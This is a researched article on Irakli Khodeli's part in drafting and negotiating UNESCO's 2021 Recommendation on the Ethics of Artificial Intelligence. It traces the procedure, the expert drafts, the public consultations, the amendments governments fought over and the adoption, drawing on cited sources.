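# Irakli Khodeli's role in preparing and negotiating UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

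## The Recommendation and Khodeli's post at UNESCO

Irakli Khodeli is a staff member of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He returned to its Paris headquarters in 2020 to support the "elaboration, adoption and implementation" of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member countries adopted on 23 November 2021. He later led the unit that helps governments apply it. UNESCO documented the making of the text at length, but the quoted phrase is the fullest account of Khodeli's own part in 2020 and 2021 in his official biographies.

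What that phrase could cover depends on how UNESCO makes such texts and on what this one contains.

### How UNESCO makes a recommendation

UNESCO can set international norms by convention or by recommendation. A convention is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, and adopting one takes a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, the meeting of all Member States every two years. A recommendation needs only a simple majority and no ratification. Under the rules in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), the General Conference uses a recommendation to formulate principles and norms on a question and invite Member States to take "legislative or other steps" to apply them at home.

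In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the General Conference recommends that Member States apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". A recommendation still requires each Member State to submit it to its competent national authorities within a year of the close of the General Conference session, and to report to the General Conference on what it has done. A government could meet both of these procedural duties without changing any laws.

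UNESCO needs at least two sessions of its General Conference to make a recommendation. Before the first session, a proposal must have a preliminary study and be examined by the Executive Board, a smaller body of elected Member States. For AI, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, COMEST, produced a preliminary study in 2019. The General Conference then decides whether to regulate the question and in what form. It may not vote on a text until its next ordinary session. It commissioned the AI text in November 2019, so it could adopt one in November 2021 at the earliest.

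Between the sessions the Director-General, who heads UNESCO's staff, has to produce a draft. The manual sets minimum intervals for each step. Counted back from 9 November 2021, when the session opened, and assuming that the intervals of the 1996 edition still applied, they give these latest dates:

| Step | Who acts | Interval before the session | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report, with or without a first draft, reaches governments | Director-General | 14 months | 9 September 2020 |
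| Comments reach the Director-General | Member States | 10 months | 9 January 2021 |
| Final report with a draft text goes to governments | Director-General | 7 months | 9 April 2021 |
| Special committee meets, if the General Conference wants one | Technical and legal experts whom governments appoint | 4 months | 9 July 2021 |
| Committee's approved draft goes to governments | Special committee | 70 days | 31 August 2021 |

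The rules make the Director-General responsible for the draft but do not specify who writes it. In March 2020, UNESCO appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 independent experts to write the first draft of the AI text. Government experts negotiated the wording in 2021.

Khodeli worked in the secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, which has no vote at any stage of the procedure. The Director-General attends the meetings of governments without the right to vote, and staff may not take instructions from any government. Governments send their comments to the Director-General, and the final report must contain a draft based on them, so a staff member might well influence the wording at that point. The rules establish only that this opportunity existed, and the working papers would be needed to find out whether any particular person used it.

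### What the adopted text contains

The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs after a long preamble. UNESCO chose not to give one fixed definition of AI because it would have to change with the technology. The text covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". It is addressed first to the Member States, but it also guides "AI actors", meaning anyone involved at any stage of a system's life, from researchers and companies to end-users.

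Most of the Recommendation's substance is in its values, principles and policy areas. The values are ideals, the principles express them more concretely, and the policy areas list actions for governments to take.

| Layer | Paragraphs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Four values | 13–24 | Human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity; environment and ecosystem flourishing; diversity and inclusiveness; living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
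| Ten principles | 25–47 | Proportionality and avoidance of harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; accountability and responsibility; public awareness and literacy; adaptive governance and collaboration among many stakeholders |
| Eleven policy areas | 50–130 | Ethical impact assessment; ethical governance and stewardship; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment and ecosystems; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

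The policy areas take up 81 of the 141 paragraphs. UNESCO's staff regarded this as a selling point. In *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, slides for a World Intellectual Property Organization meeting two months before the vote, Dafna Feinholz (2021) listed the emphasis on "how" among the draft's unique features.

The Recommendation addresses the needs of poorer countries first in its values and then, more specifically, in its principles. Under the value of diversity and inclusiveness, paragraph 21 states that others should help these countries overcome their lack of infrastructure, skills and legal frameworks, and never take advantage of it. Under the principle of fairness and non-discrimination, paragraph 28 assigns this task to the most technologically advanced countries, which have "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced".

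The policy areas set out how Member States should support poorer countries. Under the governance chapter (paragraph 60), they should make sure that these countries take an active part in international discussions on AI, for instance by providing funds, and should make it easier for their people to travel to the meetings. Under the chapter on development (paragraphs 80 and 81), they should contribute expertise, money, data and infrastructure, and promote research centres that give researchers from poorer countries a larger share of the leadership. Under the chapter on education and research (paragraph 109), they should encourage companies to open their data to scientists in those countries. Even these provisions set no sums or deadlines.

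The Recommendation says that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, that states should not give AI systems legal personality, and that humans should generally make life-and-death decisions themselves. When values or principles conflict in practice, it calls for a case-by-case assessment, guided by proportionality and within the limits of human rights law.

### The two assessments

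An ethical impact assessment, the first of the eleven policy areas, is a procedure for finding the likely harms and benefits of an AI system before and during its use. It should identify effects on human rights, labour rights and the environment, with particular attention to marginalised and vulnerable people, and ways to prevent, reduce and monitor the risks. If a system may endanger human rights, its makers should test it broadly before putting it on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. Governments should set the procedure in regulation, especially for public authorities, and provide for external review. The assessment should also include a gender perspective and, for personal data, a privacy impact assessment.

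A readiness assessment examines how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO promised in the text to develop a method for "interested Member States", so assessment is voluntary. Each result applies only to the time of the assessment, because UNESCO treats readiness as something that changes. Feinholz's slides from September 2021 used the term "readiness benchmarking methodology", which became "readiness assessment methodology" in the adopted text.

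Both tools were still only planned when the General Conference voted. UNESCO launched them on 13 December 2022 in Prague, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. By then the readiness assessment covered five areas of a country: laws and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Governments still use it. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* describes a report that UNESCO and the Indian government launched at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, after consultations with more than 600 stakeholders.

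### Khodeli's career in official biographies

Khodeli's biographies are clearest about his work helping countries use the Recommendation. The fullest, MWC Barcelona's *Irakli Khodeli*, is an undated speaker page for the mobile industry's trade fair. According to the page, Khodeli has been with UNESCO since 2006. In Paris he was on the team for Bioethics and Ethics of Science and Technology, where he supported international standard-setting on new technologies and led the development of programmes that help countries turn global norms into national policy.

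From 2015 to 2020 Khodeli headed the Social and Human Sciences Unit at UNESCO's regional science bureau in Jakarta. The post covered Brunei Darussalam, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Timor-Leste, and subjects ranging from social inclusion and human rights to bioethics and sustainability science. It gave him experience with governments and the ethics of science before he worked on the Recommendation, though the biography mentions no work on AI in Jakarta. He returned to headquarters in 2020 to support the Recommendation, and at the time of writing he was leading the Ethics of AI team.

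The biographies do not agree on every date. ITU's *WSIS Action Lines C10*, the programme of a 2023 session at a United Nations forum on the information society, gives 2014 as the start of Khodeli's time in Jakarta, a difference of one year that matters little for the Recommendation. The month of Khodeli's return to Paris matters more, and "since 2020" leaves it open. UNESCO appointed the expert group in March 2020, and governments were due to receive the preliminary report by early September. A staff member who arrived in January could have helped to set up the drafting, while one who arrived in October would have missed the first draft.

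A speaker biography is good evidence that Khodeli worked at UNESCO, that he held a certain title at the time of the event, and that he or his office wanted to present his return to Paris as connected with the Recommendation. The speaker or the speaker's office normally supplies the biography, the organisers print it, and colleagues can see it, so inventing an employer or job title would be foolish.

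The Barcelona speaker page is poor evidence for what Khodeli did from day to day, because "support" might mean drafting paragraphs, sorting comments, briefing delegates or booking interpreters. Another speaker page, also titled *Irakli Khodeli*, for a panel on neural data and privacy on 13 May 2025, repeats the Barcelona text word for word, so it isn't independent evidence. Its date shows that he was "Head of Ethics of AI Unit" by then. The 2023 programme doesn't give him that title and describes him as coordinating the implementation of the Recommendation and of UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics. None of the three sources gives his title during 2020 and 2021.

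### Khodeli's place in the hierarchy

UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector was responsible for the Recommendation during the drafting and negotiations. Gabriela Ramos led the sector as Assistant Director-General. A UNESCO brochure on the Recommendation gives Ramos that title in its foreword, but it came out after the adoption, so it is only indirect evidence for the title in the earlier years. The slides of 22 September 2021 list Feinholz as Chief of Section, Bioethics and Ethics of Science and Technology.

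Khodeli very probably worked under Feinholz. His biography places him in a team with the same name as Feinholz's section but gives no dates, so he may have belonged to it before his time in Jakarta, after it, or both. The published Recommendation has the reference SHS/BIO/PI/2021/1, in which the first two elements look like abbreviations for the sector and for bioethics. That would fit a text managed by Feinholz's section, and a staff member who came back to work on the text would naturally have joined that section. If Khodeli did work under Feinholz, there were at least two levels of management between him and the Director-General, who was responsible for the draft.

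It is unconfirmed whether Khodeli still heads the unit in December 2026. The latest dated listing is from the summer of 2025. BRIDGES's *Enabling Ethical AI for Present and Future Generations* lists him as "Head of Ethics of AI Team" among the speakers at a side event of UNESCO's third Global Forum in Bangkok. Globethics (2025), one of the organisers, dates the side event to 23 June. The fourth forum opened in Riyadh on 15 September 2026. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, and does not mention Khodeli, but a short news report on an opening ceremony would rarely name a head of unit.

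## How the text was drafted and discussed in 2020

The expert group wrote two drafts of the Recommendation in 2020, one in the spring and one at the end of the summer, and UNESCO ran a large consultation between them. The working papers show a good deal about what the secretariat as a whole contributed, but they do not name Khodeli.

### The mandate and the background paper

When the General Conference commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019, it called the text "timely and relevant" and based its discussion on a preliminary study by COMEST, a body of independent experts. COMEST concentrated on AI's implications for UNESCO's own fields of education, science, culture and communication. It thought that peace, sustainability, gender equality and the particular challenges for Africa deserved separate attention. It also drew twelve general principles, including explainability, accountability,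 inclusiveness and democracy, from existing conventions and literature.

Besides this study, the expert group received a background paper dated 10 April, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020). *Toward a Draft Text* contained an outline of the future text, long tables of principles and policy actions from other organisations, and three proposed "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. It mainly argued that principles would be easy to find, since many organisations had already converged on similar ones. However, it described existing guidelines as "vague and hard to implement", and so recommended that the experts attach actions for governments and companies to their principles.

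One proposed action was an ethical impact assessment. The first question would be whether a public body should use AI for a given purpose at all, and the next would be which method suited that purpose. The paper also raised the idea of ethics officers with the power to veto projects.

The experts were free to reject all of this. UNESCO said the group was independent in deciding the draft's content and structure. The secretariat would help prepare the group's reports, produce and translate its official documents, and handle the logistics of its meetings.

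### The first version

The 24 experts came from all of UNESCO's regions. Because of the pandemic, they worked online for six weeks, from late March to early May. Their draft, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), came out on 15 May with six values, twelve principles and eleven policy actions.

The experts used much of the background paper. They kept its three values and added human dignity, living in harmony and trustworthiness. Their chapters follow its outline almost heading for heading. They also kept its wording in the passage on impact assessment. In both papers, the assessment serves to "predict consequences, mitigate risks, avoid harmful consequences", and public authorities ask the same two opening questions. The experts included ethics officers but left out their veto.

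The background paper supplied the outline of the first draft and some of its language. If UNESCO's staff wrote the paper, this is the best evidence from 2020 that they influenced the draft's substance. However, no author is named on the title page or in the acknowledgement, which mentions only the government of Japan, which paid for the paper. The paper also dates from early enough in the year that Khodeli may not yet have returned to Paris.

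### The consultations

From June to August, UNESCO collected reactions to the May version through three channels, according to the cover of the revised September text, *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

| Channel | Who ran it | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Public online consultation | UNESCO | More than 800 responses |
| Regional and subregional online meetings | UNESCO with host countries and institutions | More than 500 participants |
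| Deliberation workshops, open to citizens | Partner organisations | About 500 participants |

Together the three channels produced more than 50,000 comments, according to the September cover. But Feinholz attributed all 50,000 to the online consultation that November, according to the live-caption transcript of the Internet Governance Forum session *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). Feinholz also seems to have put the number of regional meetings at eleven, though the caption is garbled. If Feinholz was right about the comments, each online response averaged about sixty, which would make sense if UNESCO counted every questionnaire answer separately. Either way, the comments came from roughly 1,800 responses and participants, or fewer people if some used more than one channel.

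The public also had little time to comment on the text's 111 paragraphs. UNESCO (2020) announced the online consultation on 15 July, and Computer Weekly (2020) gave 31 July as the closing date, just over two weeks later. However, the text had been public since May.

One of the regional meetings took place online from 27 to 29 July for 23 countries of central and eastern Europe and the Caucasus. The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), based in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices, organised it with Slovenia's education ministry and national commission for UNESCO, and with UNESCO headquarters. IRCAI's detailed programme, *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, lists Gabriela Ramos, the Assistant Director-General, as the only speaker from headquarters. She had half an hour on the first morning to explain the mandate, the online survey and what UNESCO would do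 with the results.

Members of the expert group then presented the draft themselves. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem introduced the key issues, and four other experts took participants through the opening chapters. On the second day, three working groups discussed the text for two hours. Their moderators and rapporteurs met in closed session to agree on reports, which they presented on the third day. None of the moderators or rapporteurs in the programme came from UNESCO headquarters. IRCAI's *AI and Ethics* adds that the centre wrote the report of the meeting and helped combine the feedback from the other regions. Headquarters staff may have done much behind the scenes, but they handed at least part of the summarising to an outside centre.

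Egypt's communications ministry hosted the Arab regional meeting on 10 and 11 August with more than 30 experts, according to India Education Diary's *The draft text of the UNESCO Recommendation*. Some groups sent written comments. Open Net, a South Korean digital rights group, asked the Asia-Pacific consultation in its *Comments on the first version of a draft text of a Recommendation* (2020) to add United Nations resolutions on privacy to the preamble, including one the General Assembly passed in 2013. The experts drafting the text did not add the 2013 resolution in September.

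Twelve UN bodies, led by UNESCO, drafted the UN agencies' joint comments, and a committee of the UN system discussed them online on 29 July, with Ramos as moderator. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020), several members wanted a more ambitious text and clearer definitions. Ramos replied that some terms, including "AI" and "ethics", might have no definition acceptable to the whole UN system. The committee asked UNESCO to work the members' suggestions into the comments.

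UNESCO was therefore leading the preparation of comments on a draft that its own secretariat was servicing. The final comments, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), repeat two passages from UNESCO's April background paper almost word for word. One is about conflicts between principles, such as the conflict between privacy and the larger datasets that might reduce bias. The other recommends solidarity as a principle, for the sake of "supporting AI development and redistribution of the benefits of AI". UNESCO staff most likely reused their own paper. If so, the secretariat had a second chance to put its ideas to the experts, this time with the backing of the other agencies.

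### What changed between May and September

The experts revised the text in August and early September. Their new draft of 7 September had ten principles and ten policy areas. The UN agencies had asked for fewer values, and the experts cut them from six to four. The agencies had also found the division of the principles into two groups unclear, and the experts dropped it. Many provisions were new or firmer.

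| Subject | May version | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | States "are encouraged to introduce" it; part of the last policy action | States "should introduce" it; first policy area |
| Sharing code and datasets | Transparency "does not usually include" this | Transparency "may also require" this if serious harm to human rights is likely |
| Life-and-death decisions | No specific rule | "Final human determination should apply" |
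| International legal framework | States "should consider" developing one | States "should develop and implement" one |
| Gender | Paragraphs under several policy actions | A policy area of its own |
| Readiness assessment | None | UNESCO will develop a method |

The change on transparency matters most for companies. A company could have cited the May version to defend keeping its code secret, but a regulator could cite the same principle in the September draft to ask for the code, at least in grave cases.

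A few provisions became weaker. In May the experts wanted states to ensure that harms from AI could be "investigated, punished, and redressed", but in September they left out punishment. They also kept their call for research on safety and security risks but deleted its mention of "long-term AI" and its stated aim "to avoid catastrophic harms".

It is hard to tell which changes the consultation caused, because the draft contains no reasons for individual changes. The clearest link is a sentence in the UN agencies' comments, which said that safe AI depends on "sustainable, privacy-protective data access frameworks". It reappears almost unchanged in the September principle on safety and security. UNESCO suggested solidarity in April, the experts left it out in May, and the UN agencies recommended it in August. The consultation may therefore have brought UNESCO's idea back to the experts, who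 in September gave the most technologically advanced countries "an obligation of solidarity with the least advanced". This became "a responsibility" in the adopted text.

### Governments' comments and Radwan's worry

UNESCO sent the September draft to its Member States that month and asked for written comments by 31 December. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), 48 Member States and two observers replied, compared with the 102 Member States that took part in the 2021 negotiations. The secretariat worked their comments into the text in early 2021.

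Sally Radwan, one of the experts, was an adviser to Egypt's minister responsible for AI and a member of the African Union's working group on the subject. At the Internet Governance Forum in November 2020, while governments were still preparing their replies, Radwan argued that a global text has to be general enough for every country to accept and specific enough to be useful, and that these requirements are incompatible. Radwan said that in most such negotiations "you keep watering down the language" until nobody can apply it.

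Radwan compared Finland with Egypt to show why a precise global target would not work either. If every country had to educate one per cent of its population about AI, Finland would need to teach about 50,000 people, practically all of whom had finished high school. Egypt would need to teach a million, in a country where about 70 per cent of people could read, and would have to start many of them on literacy and digital skills. It would also have to decide whether to take the money from basic education. Radwan added that some countries lacked the legal framework for the laws that a recommendation might ask them to pass.

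Radwan's answer was the readiness assessment that the experts had added in September. It would establish how prepared a country was and how UNESCO, other organisations or other countries could help close the gaps. The common text could then stay general, while each country worked out the specific steps. Radwan called this "a bold step" and hoped Member States would accept it.

The tool deals well with countries' different starting points, but it is less useful for deciding whose ethical standards to apply, another problem that Radwan raised. Some countries highly value safety nets for workers whose jobs are at risk, while others think such measures slow innovation. An assessment can show that a country has no safety net, but not whether it should have one. It also doesn't stop governments from weakening the common text. The firmer wording of September is not evidence against Radwan's worry,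 because governments had not yet begun to negotiate.

Radwan recommended that regions agree on their positions before the negotiations. The African Union's working group had tried this informally, and Radwan and others in the expert group had used its discussions there. If every region did the same, UNESCO would have to reconcile six positions instead of 193.

### The secretariat's part and Khodeli's

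On the cover of the September draft, UNESCO credits the Assistant Director-General and the bioethics section with supporting the expert group, but names no individual. The support certainly included documents and meetings, which were the secretariat's duties under the April paper. It may also have included some editing, since the same paper gave the secretariat the job of finalising the September draft before it went to governments.

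No known draft, agenda or meeting report from 2020 names Khodeli, but this is weak evidence that he was absent, because these papers rarely name any staff apart from Ramos and Feinholz. According to MWC Barcelona, he returned to headquarters that year, but what he did there in 2020 is unknown. The closest thing to a team list is from the Internet Governance Forum session in November, where the moderator, Sasha Rubel of UNESCO, thanked Feinholz and the team, whom the captions give as "Tee-Wee, maxim and others". Khodeli could have been one of the others. The earliest known paper from the process that names him is UNESCO's notice for the 2021 negotiations, *Intergovernmental Meeting related to the draft Recommendation*, which lists him as the contact.

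## How governments negotiated and adopted the text in 2021

UNESCO's notice for the 2021 negotiations, *Intergovernmental Meeting related to the draft Recommendation on the Ethics*, includes the line "Contact: Irakli Khodeli". It also gave governments the dates of the two sessions, and the agenda and rules of procedure in six languages. The available copy is on a mirror site, not UNESCO's own, but its dates and description of the committee match UNESCO's other papers, so it is probably faithful.

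The contact for such a meeting usually answers delegations' questions about registration, documents and deadlines, and passes harder ones to colleagues. The listing is therefore good evidence that Khodeli worked on the negotiations and dealt with governments. It doesn't prove that he wrote any of the draft, advised the chair or spoke in a session.

The undated notice described the Director-General's final report, with the draft text, as "available soon". According to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021), governments learned of the two sessions in January 2021 and received the report in March. UNESCO therefore probably posted the notice between January and March, around the time its staff were revising the draft.

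### The secretariat's revision

The secretariat influenced the wording most directly through that revision. Independent experts had written both drafts of 2020, but the secretariat's staff revised the text themselves. They spent January and February 2021 "addressing and integrating" comments, some proposing new wording, from 48 Member States and two observers, as the rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, wrote in UNESCO's final report on the meeting.

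The staff made substantive changes to the draft. The September version had ten policy areas and the version that governments negotiated had eleven, so the staff must have added a chapter or split one, perhaps because a government had asked for it. Where two governments wanted opposite changes, the staff had to choose between them, find a compromise or leave the sentence alone. Geingos did not explain how they chose or name anyone who did the work.

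Mariana Todorova of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, who took part in the drafting, counted six Bulgarian changes in the final draft, according to BTA's *UNESCO Draft Recommendations on AI Ethics Include Six Bulgarian Redactions*. One was that consumers should know when a product or service comes from AI or with its help, and paragraph 38 of the adopted text includes this idea. Another was informed consent for monitoring through wearable or implanted devices. BTA did not report when the changes were made. The secretariat may have added them during the winter, or delegates may have agreed on them later.

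### How the meeting worked

About 300 people representing 102 Member States and 49 observers took part in the online sessions, which Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired. At the first session he proposed four criteria for amendments, and all the Member States agreed to them. An amendment had to be of high importance to the country, concern the substance of the text, preserve the effectiveness of a non-binding instrument, and avoid matters of style and points that delegates had already debated.

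Delegates covered only a small part of the text in the five days in April. They left several of the first 25 paragraphs in square brackets, which usually mark wording still in dispute, and did not reach the preamble or anything from paragraph 26 onwards. They agreed to hold intersessional consultations, which ran from 1 to 18 June, according to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*. Over twelve days and more than 40 hours, 130 experts from 70 countries went through over 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134. They spent an average of about eight minutes on each amendment, and since some paragraphs took many hours, others must have gone through very quickly.

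The consultations had no power to make decisions. The full meeting approved most of their proposals one by one in the last week of June. Member States could ask to reopen a point but could not introduce new amendments at that stage, and this rule blocked proposals from Iran and Russia.

These procedures favoured the existing draft. Delegates often withdrew amendments that found no support, which left the original wording in place. Two of the paragraphs in brackets, on harm to human beings and on proportionality, came out of the negotiations unchanged. The secretariat's choices in January and February therefore mattered more than they would have if governments had started without a draft.

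The secretariat may also have influenced which amendments delegates discussed. Before the consultations, governments received a draft on 17 May with the April amendments that met the four criteria, and a fuller version on 31 May with the later ones. Staff would normally judge for a chair whether amendments met the criteria, and the amendments might well have gone first to the contact person, but Geingos did not record whether either happened.

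### Ethics and human rights law

On the last day of the first session, the human rights group Global Partners Digital published *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), in which it called UNESCO's choice of an "ethical" approach disappointing. It argued that human rights law already covers most of the harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and has a standing around the world that no new ethical framework could match. It also argued that a separate ethical standard might suggest that this law was inadequate, and that some governments would use the standard to avoid their obligations.

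Some Member States had a similar worry about the preamble and wanted it to be clear that ethical values supplement existing law and do not replace or shape it. Many others answered that the proposed amendments would completely change the paragraph's meaning. The chair of the expert group, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, assured delegates that the experts did not intend to replace law and that ethical reflection could help people understand the issues. The first group still insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top.

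They got most of what they wanted, though the paragraph itself contains no ranking. In the adopted text, ethical values "can help develop and implement rights-based policy measures and legal norms". The next paragraph makes ethical standards conditional on "full respect of international law, in particular human rights law". An earlier version of that paragraph referred to "harmonizing" legal norms on AI. Some delegates objected that nobody had an international mandate to harmonize them and that a variety of norms might be useful, so the meeting settled on "developing" norms. Russia considered even this premature and recorded a reservation.

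Governments were less willing to recognise rights beyond the established lists. They removed the word "right" from passages on access to information and on being told about algorithmic processing, but kept it for privacy. Global Partners Digital nevertheless judged the final text to be more clearly grounded in human rights law than earlier versions, but objected to undefined terms such as "just" societies, which governments could interpret as they liked.

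### Legal personality

Paragraph 68 states that AI systems should not have legal personality, meaning that the law should not treat them as holders of rights and duties, the way it treats companies. If it did, the makers of an AI system might argue that the system should answer for the damage it caused instead of them. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* reported that responsibility "must always lie with natural or legal persons", meaning people and existing bodies such as companies.

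Governments strongly agreed to keep the provision to protect human oversight. Japan, which paid for the June session, commented that they should leave the question open because there was no international consensus and it might become relevant later. The rapporteur recorded Japan's comment in the report, and the provision stayed the same. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a non-binding text doesn't prevent a future government from changing its mind.

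### Code and datasets

Member States thought it important to keep the experts' provision that grave risks to human rights may require sharing code or datasets. Singapore asked for a clarification in the report, saying that such a general requirement might infringe privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity unless the text specified who should receive the material.

Singapore had a point, since a company takes much less risk by showing its code to a regulator in confidence than by publishing it. Paragraph 39 of UNESCO's published text mentions giving appropriate information to "the respective addressees" but does not identify them, so each country has to decide whether they are regulators, courts, the people affected or the public. Iran asked that states, as well as people, be informed of decisions made with algorithms, because states are responsible for security. That request,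 too, went into the report but not the text.

### The two assessments

In late June, Russia objected to what had been agreed in the consultations about the ethical impact assessment and the readiness assessment. It wanted both to be available only "upon request", and "Ethical Impact Assessment" to be written in lower case. It also thought that the monitoring chapter put too much weight on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job, and that such a long chapter was premature for so new a subject.

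Because these were new amendments, Al Mulla refused to open them for discussion and had Russia's concern recorded instead. Many delegates disagreed with Russia. They argued that UNESCO regularly develops methods and helps countries build their skills, and that the consultations had already added the words "interested Member States" to paragraph 49. Russia therefore already had most of what it wanted on the main point, since UNESCO would work only with countries that wanted the tools.

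The meeting then asked the secretariat to speak. Gabriela Ramos, the Assistant Director-General, said that UNESCO was there to support Member States with practical tools and guidance, that this was part of its mandate, and that it had done similar work for many earlier texts. UNESCO also had an interest in keeping the two tools, because they would give its staff a role in applying the Recommendation for years. Both tools stayed in the text, and Russia reserved its position.

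Russia also seems to have got the lower case it wanted, though probably through copy-editing. Paragraph 4 still has the capitals in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the meeting approved on 25 June, but not in the published version. The other differences between the two versions in the preamble and the first twelve paragraphs are also editorial, which suggests that the staff did not change the substance of those parts after governments had agreed on it.

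Geingos recorded only one other intervention by the secretariat. Delegates were deleting long lists of organisations from the text, but they kept the names of UNESCO's own ethics committees after a clarification from Ramos. Ramos made both interventions, and both concerned UNESCO's own role. At the end of the report, Geingos wrote that the Assistant Director-General "and her team" supported members throughout. Khodeli was very probably on that team, as he was the contact for the meeting, but Geingos did not name him or describe what the team did.

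### Russia, Iran and the word "voluntary"

*Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski 2024) describes the negotiations as an intense struggle over every detail. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Russia, Iran and others, who wanted each state to keep control over its own regulation, strongly opposed an approach that mainly Western countries promoted. Geingos's report supports the account of Russian and Iranian opposition. It attributes positions to Iran in ten paragraphs, to Russia in nine, and to no other country in more than two. It can't confirm that the approach's supporters were mainly Western, because it usually names a government only when that government lost an argument and wanted its view recorded, and it refers to the winners only as "many Member States".

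| Subject | Who wanted what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence of human rights (paragraph 65) | Iran and Russia wanted to delete it | Original wording stayed |
| Open data (paragraph 75) | Russia and Iran wanted a reference to domestic legislation | Rejected |
| Whistle-blowers' protection | Russia and Iran called it meaningless under their own laws | Phrase stayed |
| "Gender diversity" (paragraph 92) | Russia preferred "gender equality" or a mention of boys and men | Original wording stayed |
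| Languages for teaching AI ethics (paragraph 106) | Russia feared that leaving out "minority languages" would exclude their speakers | "Local languages, including indigenous languages" |
| Sanctions by single countries | Iran and a few others wanted protection against them | Rejected, but the preamble gained "including through multilateralism" |
| Right to development | Iran and others wanted an explicit mention | The preamble cites the UN declaration of 1986 |
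| UN Charter | Iran wanted several references | One in paragraph 9 and one in the preamble |

Iran and Russia mostly obtained changes to the wording of the preamble, while the provisions on what governments should do changed little. Their most visible gain was Russia's proposal that Member States should apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", which the other governments accepted, although several thought this was obvious.

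The phrase made no legal difference, because no UNESCO recommendation is binding. But it weakened the text politically, since a government that ignores the text can now quote it in its defence. IPS put the word "voluntary" in the first sentence of its story on the adoption. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) similarly treats the text as a political commitment without legal force.

Governments that wanted a strong text also used its voluntary status to support their case. They rejected the reference to domestic legislation partly because a non-binding text could not override national law. In the last debate, on the role of companies, delegates resisted weakening the language too much because they had just added "voluntary" one paragraph earlier. Under the modest wording they kept, Member States should engage businesses "to ensure that they play their respective roles".

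Governments weakened some of the text, as Sally Radwan had feared, including the wording on rights and on legal norms. But they kept the provisions on code, legal personality and whistle-blowers, as well as both assessments.

### The adoption

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. The best evidence is the adopted text, which gives this date in a clause that had no date in the June draft. UNESCO (2023) repeats it in a brochure. UNESCO's web page gives 24 November, the last day of the session. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) puts the adoption on a Thursday, which would be 25 November, and Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* explicitly gives that date. But IPS reported that Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General, presented the text to journalists in Paris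 on 25 November.

UNESCO had 193 Member States at the time. The United States had left and followed the negotiations as an observer. It returned in 2023, after 132 members voted for its readmission and ten, including China, voted against it, as Wong reported in the South China Morning Post. This is why later works such as *The Gender Code* (2025) apply the Recommendation to 194 states. In 2025 the United States announced that it was leaving again. A Chinese official quoted in Solar Daily counted this as its third withdrawal.

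According to the brochure, the General Conference adopted the text by acclamation, meaning without a counted vote. No country blocked it, but the figure of 193 is not a count of governments that voted for the text or signed it. Only 102 governments had taken part in the negotiations.

### States that practise what the text rejects

Paragraph 26 contains the sentence that got the most attention: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or supposed trustworthiness. Global Partners Digital welcomed the sentence as an addition to earlier versions, so governments may have added it during the 2021 sessions. Geingos did not mention it, and it is unclear who proposed or resisted it.

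Journalists quickly pointed out that some countries that had adopted the text were carrying out the kind of surveillance it rejected. IPS wrote that members known for such surveillance often target minorities and dissidents, including writers and artists. Computer Weekly cited research published that October that found the governments of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan were using digital technology to spy illegally on their citizens. It also named the United Kingdom, whose intelligence agency GCHQ had unlawfully analysed phone, internet and email records. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* contrasted the text with surveillance in China, which had 16 of the world's 20 most heavily watched cities by one firm's count.

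UNESCO officials admitted to IPS that there had been "difficult conversations", but named no country. Ramos defended the sentence by saying that these technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights. Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), which summarises a Politico article, reports that she did not comment on whether China would comply. When journalists asked what a non-binding text could achieve, officials replied that Member States realised the world needed the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction.

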